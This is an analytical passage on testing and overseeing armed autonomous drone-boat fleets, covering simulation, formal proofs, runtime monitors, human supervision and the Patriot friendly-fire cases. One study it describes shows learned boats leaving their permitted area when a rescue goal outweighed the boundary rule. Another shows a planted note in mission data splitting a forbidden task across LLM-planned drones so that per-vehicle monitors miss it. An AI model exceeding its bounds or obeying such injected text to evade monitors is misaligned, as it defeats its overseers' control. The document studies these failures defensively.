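| Stage | What the boats may do | What the navy can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Label real traffic, unarmed and at a distance | How often the software calls harmless craft hostile | How people react when a boat approaches |
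| Shadowing | Approach, hail and follow, still unarmed | How real paddlers and fishermen respond | How operators behave with live weapons |
| Armed, away from civilians | Attack with a person's approval in waters with almost no civilian traffic | Whether weapons, links and approvals work together | Mistakes about craft that rarely go there |
| Armed, off the busy coast | Attack with a person's approval among civilian traffic | How the whole system performs | Errors too rare to have happened yet |

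The first stage supplies many of the encounters needed to measure the error rate. Off a coast with 1,000 contacts a day, five unarmed boats meet 30,000 contacts in real traffic in a month. The software only records each contact it would have asked to attack, so its mistakes harm no one. If five of the contacts recorded that month were harmless vessels, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 2,900, and the developers have five recordings to study. However, the same ferries pass every day, so the number of independent encounters is much smaller than 30,000.

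Officials are moving in this direction, mainly for speed. DOT&E plans to use data from early releases of a product in its evaluations, alongside tests by contractors and the military. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises the Navy for fixing the requirements of its largest sea drones at the start. To get useful equipment to the fleet sooner, it recommends the iterative methods of leading companies, which refine a product as users try it. A company can correct a product's faults after users complain, but a fault in an armed fleet could kill a paddler before anyone corrects it.

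Staged release therefore requires the navy to find out what each vessel the boats flagged was, by sending someone to look or by tracing it back to its harbour. Without that check, an armed boat that destroys a kayak may record a successful attack on a hostile craft, and the error makes it look more reliable. The boats must also log uneventful encounters, because the navy can't calculate an error rate without them. A boat that explodes on impact has to transmit its log beforehand.

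The navy also needs to decide in advance how many mistakes will stop the release and who can order the stop. If the officer responsible for delivering the boats on time decides this after a mistake, that officer can easily find a reason to treat the mistake as an exception. The boats should go back at least one stage after each move to a new coast and each major update, because their earlier record comes from other waters or other software.

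Monitoring after release limits how long a bad fleet stays in use, but it can't prevent the first wrongful attack.

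## Can simulation and mathematical proof fill the gap?

Testing every combination of conditions at sea would take 3.6 million staged encounters and about 205 years. A computer that simulates one encounter a second would finish in six weeks without endangering anyone. A mathematical proof could cover every case at once, including cases that nobody thought to stage. *Runtime assurance*, a less ambitious method, adds a separate, simpler monitor that checks the boat's software as it runs and overrides the software when it is about to break a stated rule.

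### Simulation

The simplest way to use a simulator is to run encounters at random and count the failures. If failures are rare, random runs will find few of them, so testers can have a program search for them instead. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used one such method, *adaptive stress-testing*, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They simulated a ship with collision-avoidance software and let a learning program steer the other ships around it. The rewards encouraged collisions but discouraged unrealistically abrupt turns.

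The trained program still worked after the team switched to a different version of the collision-avoidance software. A navy that updates its boats' software every month could therefore test each update against the same simulated opponent.

This method also works when companies keep their code secret. Each company supplies a sealed model that exchanges inputs and outputs with the others, so testers could combine one company's hull with another's autonomy software, as the Pentagon did with real boats. Testers might have learned from such a simulation how an 80-metre distance rule affects a drone boat under tow, but only if the model had included the towrope.

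Engineers can replay any collision the search finds and fix its cause. If the search finds none, the software may be safe or the search may have missed something. Sitorus and colleagues state that their method doesn't prove the software correct. It doesn't directly give a failure rate either. Suppose the search program produces 40 attacks on a simulated kayak in 1,000 runs. This doesn't mean the attack rate at sea is 4%, because the program is designed to find situations that cause attacks. To estimate the real rate, testers would need to know how common each situation is at sea, including how often a frightened paddler flees towards the guarded ship.

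The results also depend on the simulator's *fidelity*, or how closely it matches reality. A simulator can model hulls and engines accurately and still be useless for the kayak problem if it gives the boats perfect sensors. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) therefore includes the effect of weather on sensors. It also describes a method for testing software in 22 standard encounters with a high risk of collision, but a fleet could do well on measures such as how close the vessels pass and still mistake kayaks for attack craft.

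Another weakness of simulations is how they model people. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, found no standard way to simulate vessels that react to one another, so they built a model of vessels that obey the collision rules. They tested it in 4,049 critical traffic scenarios. When all the vessels used the model, none collided and about 97% reached their goals. Panicking kayakers don't behave like these vessels, so a simulation in which every kayak calmly follows the rules would never produce an escalation loop.

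Recorded traffic is more realistic but contains few dangerous encounters. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers still have only limited ways to generate many varied dangerous encounters while keeping them true to real traffic. These recordings often come from AIS, which kayaks normally don't carry, so the paddler may be missing from the data.

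### Formal verification

*Formal verification* means proving that a model of a system always has a stated property. One common technique is *model checking*, in which a program examines every state the model can reach. If a state violates the property, the program lists the steps that led there. Otherwise, the property holds for that model. Trials and simulations can't establish this for a swarm because, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out, each one covers only a particular instance of the swarm's behaviour.

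Checking every possible state of a fleet is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies with each added boat, a problem called *state explosion*. Suppose each boat can be in one of ten states, such as patrolling, inspecting a contact or returning to its post. Five boats then have 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations, and twenty boats have 10²⁰. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs a ten-thousandth of a second for five boats and about 3,200 years for twenty. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more boats in the same time.

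Ten states per boat is also unrealistically few. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, modelled robots that moved around a grid. If each of *r* robots can face *d* directions on a grid of *m* by *m* squares and has *v* other possible settings, and the swarm as a whole has *s* shared settings, the number of states is

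$$(d \times m^2 \times v)^r \times s$$

In a model with no waves, radio faults or kayaks, a robot that moves on an 8-by-8 grid with four directions and two motion settings has 512 possible states. Three robots together have between 134 million and 2.8 billion, depending on how they take turns to move. By the same formula, five would have at least 35 trillion.

The team reduced the number of cases to check by describing every robot's position relative to one of the others. If all the robots move one square north together, their formation stays the same, so the program doesn't have to check it again. On a smaller grid, this cut the time for one check from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. The rule being checked, that all the robots would eventually be in contact, was false. In one counterexample, the robots all headed south forever and one never rejoined the group.

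This shortcut works best when the surroundings are the same everywhere. If all five boats move a mile towards the beach, their formation stays the same but the danger to swimmers increases. The model then also has to include the beach's position, which adds states.

Another simplification is the *counting abstraction*, which *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) lists among the remedies for state explosion. The model records how many robots are in each state but not which ones. With ten states per boat, this leaves 2,002 possibilities for five boats and about 10 million for twenty. But while the model can show that one boat is inspecting a contact and four are patrolling, it can't show whether the inspecting boat is the one with a clear view of the paddler. It therefore can't be used to prove that the best-placed boat makes the decision.

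Designers can check only very small swarms if their model is close to the robots' real control software. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments with such models in which checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

### Proof, simulation and hardware on the same swarm

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared the methods on five small robots that fetched items in a model of a public cloakroom. One rule was that no robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds. They built formal models from the data and checked about 55 properties on them. Then they ran five trials with real robots.

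The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level. This is a good result for the methods, since the developers could have found the fault without putting a robot near a real fire exit. But the severity of the fault varied between levels. A robot was in the red zone about 7% of the time in the model based on the simple simulator, 23% in the model based on the detailed simulator, and 37% with real robots. In a 200-second run, that was 73 seconds with real robots, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. The real robots also crowded together more in the buffer around the red zone, with more than one robot there for 44 seconds, compared with 11 in the detailed simulation.

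Five trials are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the cameras tracking the real robots sometimes failed to detect them. Still, if the rule had limited each robot to 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in reality.

The agreement between proof and simulation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team built the formal models from simulator data. An error in the simulator could therefore carry over into the proof. The simple simulator, for example, assumed that the robots detected objects with 100% accuracy. The hardware trials were a more independent check.

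### A filter that keeps boats apart

Runtime assurance doesn't require anyone to foresee every encounter. The monitor only has to recognise when the boat is about to break a rule and know a safe way out. One tool for this is a *control barrier function*, a formula whose value is positive while the boat is safe and falls to zero at the limit. Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, used one based on the distance *d* between two boats and a safety radius *r* of 15 metres:

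$$h = d^2 - r^2$$

The filter allows only thrust and rudder commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The safety margin is allowed to shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. With the team's setting of α = 1 per second, two boats may approach each other at up to 11 metres a second when they are 30 metres apart, 4.4 at 20 metres and about 1 at 16 metres. At 15 metres they may not get any closer.

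Each boat's filter allows only commands that are safe even if the other boat makes the worst possible move. If a paddler 16 metres away can move at 2 metres a second, the drone boat has to back away at about 1 metre a second in case the paddler heads straight for it. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to the main software's original command.

The team simulated boats that all crossed a 64-metre circle at once, at 1 to 2 metres a second. The table compares the filter with software that follows the COLREGs, the international collision rules, over 100,000 encounters per method:

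| Method | Near misses (under 10 m) | Collisions (under 3 m) | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs only | 929 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% |

With no collisions, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about one in 33,000 encounters, if the encounters were independent. This bound applies only to the simulated boats. The near misses may be more informative. In theory, the filter keeps boats 15 metres apart, but when it worked alone, they came within 10 metres of each other 174 times.

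The theory assumes that a boat responds to commands immediately, but the simulated boats drifted and turned poorly at low thrust. It also assumes that a safe command always exists. When no command satisfies every limit, for example because boats are too close together, the filter relaxes the limits as little as possible, so its guarantee can fail in a crowd, such as five boats around one kayak.

Paine and colleagues then tried the filter on three different uncrewed vessels, the largest 16 feet long, alongside a small boat whose human driver sometimes deliberately broke the collision rules. The vessels completed several rounds in an hour, and the uncrewed ones avoided one another and the crewed boat. The test shows that the method can work on real boats with an uncooperative human nearby, but an hour is far too short to establish a collision rate.

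The speeds were also much lower than an armed boat's. With the same settings, a boat doing 35 knots towards a stationary kayak wouldn't have to slow down until it was about 41 metres away. It would then be less than two seconds from the 15-metre limit, and a real boat can't slow down instantly. A navy could choose a larger safety radius and make the boats slow down earlier, but a larger radius would make it harder to get close enough to see a paddle.

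A filter like this can prevent accidental collisions but not attacks. A boat that attacks by ramming has to get close to its target, so its designers must switch the filter off for any contact the fleet has decided to attack. If the fleet mislabels the kayak as a target, the filter won't protect the paddler.

### Meeting a boat that wasn't in training

In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour learned in simulation works on real boats. Each team of boats ran 30,000 simulated rescue missions. The software kept and altered the control programs that rescued the most swimmers, a process modelled on evolution. On the real boats, the software combined the learned behaviour with rules for avoiding collisions and staying inside an area of 100 by 60 metres. A safety filter was meant to keep the boats 13 metres apart.

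In some trials with four boats, a person drove a fifth boat that blocked them and deliberately broke right-of-way rules. The training had included no such boat. These are the results for the learned behaviour:

| | Trial 1, no disruption | Trial 1, disruption | Trial 2, no disruption | Trial 2, disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers reached in 300 seconds, out of 20 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Close encounters (under 8 m) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
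| Near misses (under 4 m) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boats that left the area | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The team coped fairly well with the disruptive boat. It reached slightly fewer swimmers, and close encounters rose from none to six over the two trials. A simple hand-written strategy also had more close encounters when the disruptive boat was present, ten instead of four. With only two trials, chance could explain much of this. The disruptive boat's driver was also trying to get in the way, not to trick the other boats into harming someone else.

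In the trials with eight boats, some boats left the area they were supposed to stay inside, a fault that did not depend on an opponent. Over three trials, boats with learned behaviour left in 11 of 24 cases, compared with 6 of 24 for the hand-written strategy. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the software gave each goal a weight and calculated the best compromise, so the goal of rescuing could override the rule about staying inside.

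An armed fleet with the same design could leave its patrol area if a target seemed important enough. If a navy wants the boats never to attack outside that area, it needs a separate check that blocks such attacks regardless of the fleet's other goals, rather than treating the boundary as one goal among several.

### When every unit complies but the group breaks the rule

A monitor on one boat can't detect the violation of a rule that only the whole fleet can break. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated surveillance mission in which language models planned tasks for three aerial drones and a ground vehicle. Their orders forbade them to assemble a complete intelligence profile of a protected site without approval. An opponent planted a note in the mission data telling them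 to divide the work. One vehicle then collected coordinates, another took images, a third recorded communications equipment, and the last mapped the access routes.

Each task was allowed, so the monitor on each vehicle reported no violation. But together the vehicles had assembled the forbidden profile. They had also exceeded a shared limit on radio transmissions, and one had entered a sensitive zone without authorisation. A monitor that combined the reports from all four vehicles detected all three violations.

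The team then tested what happens when reports go missing:

| Monitor | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per vehicle | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Group monitor that ignores gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Group monitor that tracks gaps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 "unknown" | 1 of 3, 2 "unknown" | 0 |

The best monitor numbered the reports and used an independent clock, so it could distinguish a missing report from an uneventful mission. When a report was missing, it returned "unknown" instead of an all-clear.

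A group monitor suits the five boats well because it can check rules that no boat can check alone. For example, a designer could write a rule that no more than two boats may surround an unidentified contact. In a similar test, three aerial drones each had permission to enter a zone but together exceeded its limit, and the group monitor also detected that violation. The fleet could treat "unknown" as a reason not to attack, but an opponent could then prevent attacks by jamming the reports.

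Designers also have to decide how long a boat can be silent before the monitor reacts. In the simulations, a two-second limit caused about three false alerts per mission. A ten-second limit caused none, but the monitor took about nine seconds to detect jamming, and a boat at 35 knots travels about 160 metres in that time.

Kekatos and colleagues caution that these were controlled simulations, so the perfect scores don't measure accuracy in real operations. They leave a full proof of their method to future work. The monitor checks only the rules that someone has written, and in the main tests it took the vehicles' reports as accurate. If all five boats report the kayak as an attack craft, the monitor won't flag the error.

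### "Classified as civilian" is not the same as "civilian"

A navy may be able to prove that its boats never fire on a vessel *classified* as civilian. The code that controls the weapon can be a short rule not to fire if the label is "civilian", and a program can check every path through it. But no proof about the firing code can assure the paddler that the boats will never fire on a vessel that *is* civilian, because the label could be wrong.

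Even if the proof is flawless, a fleet using the classifier from the earlier example will still label 999 of 99,900 harmless contacts as hostile, and it can fire on all of them without breaking the proven rule.

The same gap appears in other rules:

| What a navy might prove | What people want | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The boat never fires on a vessel classified as civilian | It never fires on a civilian vessel | The classification is right |
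| The boat stays 15 metres from every contact it is tracking | It never runs down a paddler | Its sensors have found the kayak |
| The boat never fires outside its patrol area | It never attacks near the beach | It knows its own position |
| No more than two boats approach one contact | They don't surround the kayak | They agree that it is one contact |

Proving that the classification is always right would require a precise definition of a civilian vessel in terms of sensor data. An engineer can define 15 metres exactly, but nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a kayak. A camera image of a fishing boat's deck also can't show whether a bomb is hidden below. Researchers can sometimes prove narrower properties of a classifier, for example that tiny changes to a given photograph of a kayak won't change its label. Such a proof doesn't help if the original label was wrong or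 if the drone boats encounter a kayak that looks different from the one in the photograph.

None of the four experiments closes this gap, because they left perception largely untested. The cloakroom robots recognised objects by printed tags. The first assumption Paine and colleagues list is that each boat has the other's position and heading. The rescue boats searched for imaginary swimmers whose positions the software supplied. The surveillance monitor relied on truthful reports. These were reasonable choices for studying coordination and control, but the results can't show how often a fleet would mistake a kayak for something else.

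A navy can reduce the gap by choosing rules that depend less on perception. A rule such as "Never fire on a contact slower than 10 knots" would protect the paddler even if the classifier chose the wrong label, as long as the software measured the speed correctly. The rule could still fail to protect the paddler if the software confused the kayak's track with a speedboat's, and it would let through an attacker who approached slowly.

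### Putting the evidence together

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. In AERoS, the procedure for robot swarms, developers build one in six stages. They define the scope, set safety requirements, decide what data and test conditions they need, design the group's behaviour, verify it, and test it on the deployed system. Each stage produces part of the argument, and the developers return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

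Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend choosing the verification method to suit each requirement. To find out whether a swarm stays safe when wheel motors fail, they suggest physical tests or simulation, because a faulty wheel is hard to describe in a formal model. To find out how often robots get stuck, they prefer a probabilistic model. For the five boats, the argument might look like this:

- *The software never fires on a contact labelled civilian.* The evidence is a proof about the firing code.
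- *The boats don't crowd or chase harmless craft.* The evidence is a formal model of the group, a simulated search for failures, and a group monitor at sea.
- *The fleet labels kayaks correctly off this coast.* The evidence is trials and recordings from that coast.
- *Conditions stay within those tested.* The evidence is a check on weather, traffic and software versions during each patrol.

The paddler's safety depends on all four claims being true. If the firing code has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong but the classifier mislabels one kayak in 100, a better proof of the code would barely reduce the paddler's risk. An assurance case helps by putting the strong and weak evidence side by side, so a reader can see that a large file of proofs and simulations supports the first two claims while a few days of kayak trials support the third.

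The argument can also fail at the links between its claims. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* notes that it isn't clear how best to link proofs about individual robots with proofs about the group, since the two often need different methods. AERoS includes a log of the differences that developers expect between testing and reality, but the log will miss any that nobody anticipates. AERoS also acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a complete worked example.

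The cloakroom example is weakest for the kayak because one of its safety requirements allows the robots to operate only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are. This sensibly avoids relying on the robots to recognise people, and a cloakroom can hand out the devices at the door. It was also the only safety requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues didn't validate in their simulator. The navy can't make every paddler off the busy coast carry a beacon, so it would have to support that part of its argument with measurements of how well its boats recognise people without one.

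## Can a human supervisor or limits on use prevent a wrongful attack?

No trial or proof can guarantee that five boats will label every kayak correctly, so the paddler needs protection that still works when the label is wrong. A navy can provide it mainly by having a person approve each attack or stop one that has begun, or by limiting where, when and against what the boats may attack.

### Fifty-six seconds

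Suppose boat 1 labels the kayak "attack craft" from a kilometre away and heads for it at its full speed of 35 knots. It would reach the kayak in about 56 seconds. In that time, the image has to reach the supervisor, the supervisor's reply has to reach the boat, and the boat has to turn away. If each radio message takes two seconds and the turn takes five, the supervisor has about 47 seconds to notice the image, judge it and reply.

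Much of that time is of little use, because the picture is poor at first. This table uses the same camera as before and shows the kayak from the side:

| Distance | Time left | Kayak's length in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 56 s | 8 pixels |
| 500 m | 28 s | 17 pixels |
| 250 m | 14 s | 33 pixels |
| 100 m | 6 s | 83 pixels |

A supervisor who waits until the paddle is visible may have less than 15 seconds left. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites first results from highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024), which suggest that people need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simplified scenarios. A survey about ordinary merchant ships suggests that people can take minutes to regain awareness of the situation, including the walk to the controls. Pressing "stop" is faster than taking over the steering, so a supervisor who is already watching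 the right screen may need less than 20 seconds, but one who has been watching another boat may need more.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) had participants supervise one or three simulated vessels, with 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a problem. Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time, and without software to support their decisions. Longer monitoring affected how bored they were, but had only minor effects on performance.

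Much of the time pressure on the supervisor comes from the drone boat's own speed. If the boat stops 250 metres from the kayak and waits for the supervisor's decision, a paddler doing 3 knots needs 2 minutes and 42 seconds to reach it, and the supervisor has a 33-pixel picture the whole time. If a bomb boat is approaching at 25 knots, stopping at that distance leaves the supervisor only 19 seconds.

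### Several alerts at once

With the classifier from the base-rate example and 1,000 contacts a day, the supervisor receives about 11 "hostile" reports a day, ten of them false. About one report every two hours is more likely to bore the supervisor than overload them. But alerts can cluster, for example when a storm sends fishing boats racing for harbour.

Suppose all five drone boats head for different fishing boats at the same time, each from a kilometre away, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge each case. The supervisor can judge only two cases in the 56 seconds before the drone boats arrive. They would then attack the other three fishing boats under human supervision, but not under human approval. If the five contacts were real attackers, requiring approval would let three of them through.

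The number of boats one person can supervise depends heavily on what happens when that person falls behind. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander who ran a swarm of 100 robots in field exercises at US Army training sites. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. Adams said this lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, but a boat at 35 knots travels more than three kilometres in three minutes.

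The phrase "one person" can also leave out much of the staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same research program that divided its people into five roles, including a commander, an operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health.

Sudden changes in the number of drones may affect a supervisor as much as the total number does. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Their accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight or more between clips, but hardly changed when the number changed by two. After small decreases, they reported a higher workload than that number of drones normally caused.

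The participants did this online and didn't have to decide whether to kill anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how many boats one person can safely monitor. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring. The person is then left with the new and awkward cases, such as a kayak crossing a patrol line.

### Trusting the machine

An operator who has time to look may still defer to the software. In an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people watched eight images flash by, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to recall which it showed. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

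The robot's answers were random. When its answer differed from theirs, people reversed their own 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 53.8%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by their wing and tail shapes. They then received advice, sometimes from an AI, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education.

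Those figures look low partly because they include trials in which the AI's advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. If operators approved 8.3% of the 999 false alarms in the base-rate example, the fleet would attack about 83 harmless vessels per 100,000 contacts.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44–45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. A rate like that would be a serious problem, because a person who ignores good warnings lets attackers through. However, the comparison includes 516 cadet trials, and the cadets had only about 520 easy rounds with an AI adviser in total (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with an AI). The figure therefore seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first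 answer, so there was no advice to reject.

The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment can't establish that, partly because the public took the test three years before the cadets did. More generally, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-trust and four that didn't. The evidence for over-trust was much weaker among experts doing their own kind of work.

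The large gap between the two experiments is probably also due to the cadets in the easy rounds being able to check the advice against the picture, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. An operator looking at an eight-pixel image of a kayak is more like Holbrook's participants, and training can't supply the missing detail.

In both experiments, people also gave their own answer before they received any advice. A drone boat would normally send the picture and the label "attack craft" together, which may make it harder for the operator to judge the picture independently. The designers could hide the label until the operator has answered, which would add a few seconds to the decision.

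### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, trained crews using Patriot, the US Army's highly automated defence against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, as a drone boat would under human approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as a drone boat would under human supervision.

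On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide. They could check very little:

- *The identification signal.* Patriot sent the aircraft a coded query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about.
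- *Other units.* The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio, and had no wider picture of the airspace.
- *The flight path.* If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

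The crew were within their rules of engagement when they fired and killed both airmen. The software also worked as specified. It classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its definition was broad enough to cover types from all over the world. The British inquiry thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left Patriot in automatic mode. Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18, and destroyed it. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know what the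 order would do or forgot under pressure.

A drone-boat fleet could have the same weakness if "ready" merely prepares the weapon in one mode and allows an attack in another.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It rated the missile defence a substantial success, since Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and very probably stopped them all. But it found three shortfalls:

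- The coded identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air-defence units didn't share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

Because of the base-rate problem, even a low error rate can produce many wrongful attacks. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but by Hawley's count, two of its 11 ballistic missile engagements were against friendly aircraft. A fleet that attacked one in every 20,500 harmless vessels would attack one about every three weeks off a coast with 1,000 contacts a day.

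The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley is less confident that people can do the job. He argues that they are very poor at monitoring for long periods and then suddenly intervening, and that a badly trained crew makes a system fully automated in practice. A general who asked for his help described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

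The Army later taught crews to question the system's labels. But as of 2017, similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

Tighter control also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more missiles came, but Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed the units from combat, because there is often too little time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile.

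### What limits can remove

A navy can also make some attacks impossible, or at least forbid them in the software, so the paddler's life doesn't depend on a person's last-minute judgement.

| Limit | Failure it removes | What can still go wrong | Military use it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside a closed area | Attacks near beaches and ferry routes | The boat miscalculates its position, or a civilian enters the area | Pursuing attackers who leave the area |
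| Short missions | Decisions based on old target lists and traffic data | A mistake in the first hour | Long patrols far from base |
| Attack only large warships | Attacks on kayaks, yachts and fishing boats | The software confuses a merchant ship or neutral warship with an enemy warship | Defence against small bomb boats |
| Attack only targets that people identified beforehand | Software choosing a target on its own | The software follows the wrong track, or the target surrenders | Attacks on unexpected threats |
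| No attack after loss of contact | Attacks that nobody can stop | Mistakes while the link works | Attacks under jamming |
| Weapons that people can disarm | Explosions after someone has recognised a mistake in time | The order arrives too late, or the boat runs the paddler down | Some reliability, since a fault or an opponent might disarm the weapon |

Splitting a day's patrol into short missions does not by itself reduce the number of false alarms. A four-hour mission meets about 167 of the day's 1,000 contacts, so it produces fewer than two false alarms on average, but six such missions a day produce the same ten as before. The benefit comes from what people do between missions, such as updating the target list and checking the sensors.

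A limit on target type can also fail if it relies on a label that is wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that Patriot never had a reason to fire at an aeroplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft. They still shot down the Tornado and the F-18 because the software had labelled both as missiles. For the drone boats, a minimum target length of 50 metres, checked by a separate sensor, would protect a kayak better than the rule "attack only warships".

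Closed areas have a similar weakness if nobody tells the people who might enter that the areas are closed. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, but the planners hadn't allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. The board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A navy could mark a lane for small craft, but the paddler may not know about it, and an attacker can use it too.

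### The kayak and the warship

Letting the five boats attack only large warships would best protect the paddler, but it would make them nearly useless as armed guards, because they are there to stop small bomb boats. They could still film approaching boats and block their way, and leave the shooting to the sailors on the guarded ship.

The same limit is much less of a problem if the navy sends the boats to attack a 150-metre enemy warship in a declared combat zone far offshore. The warship is 30 times as long as the kayak, so it spans the same number of pixels from 30 times as far away. With the example camera, the supervisor gets a 50-pixel picture of the warship at five kilometres, more than four and a half minutes before the drone boat arrives, compared with about 167 metres and nine seconds for the kayak.

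The traffic there also makes a "hostile" report more reliable. If one contact in ten is hostile, 92% of the "hostile" reports from the classifier in the earlier example are correct, compared with 9% off the busy coast. Planners can also identify the warship from photographs and intelligence before the boats leave, so a person can have hours instead of seconds to make the main decision.

Limits on use reduce the danger to neutral vessels but don't eliminate it. A neutral tanker is still protected if it enters a declared combat zone, and because a tanker can be longer than a warship, size alone may not distinguish them. If the boats take hours to arrive, the warship may have surrendered by then, or the software may have switched to tracking the tanker. The boats would also lose most of the advantages of these limits if they followed the warship into a busy port.

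### When the link fails

A serious military objection to human approval is that an opponent can stop the fleet from firing by jamming the communications link. Even if the link works, a mass attack might overwhelm the human supervisor. Despite his doubts about automation, Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

Designers can make a boat hold fire by default. In 2014, the US Navy's experimental boats had a fail-safe that left a boat "dead in the water" if it lost contact, according to Tucker's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*. But a drifting boat can be captured, or it can be hit, as happened off California in 2025. A better default for the five boats may be to keep patrolling, avoid collisions, sound warnings and stay between unknown craft and the ship, all without firing.

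Holding fire still weakens the defence, and how much depends on what else protects the ship. Off the busy coast, the sailors aboard have their own weapons, and the five boats are close enough that a directional radio or a light signal might reach them despite the jamming. A fleet hundreds of miles from any crew has no such backup, so the objection to holding fire is much stronger in that case.

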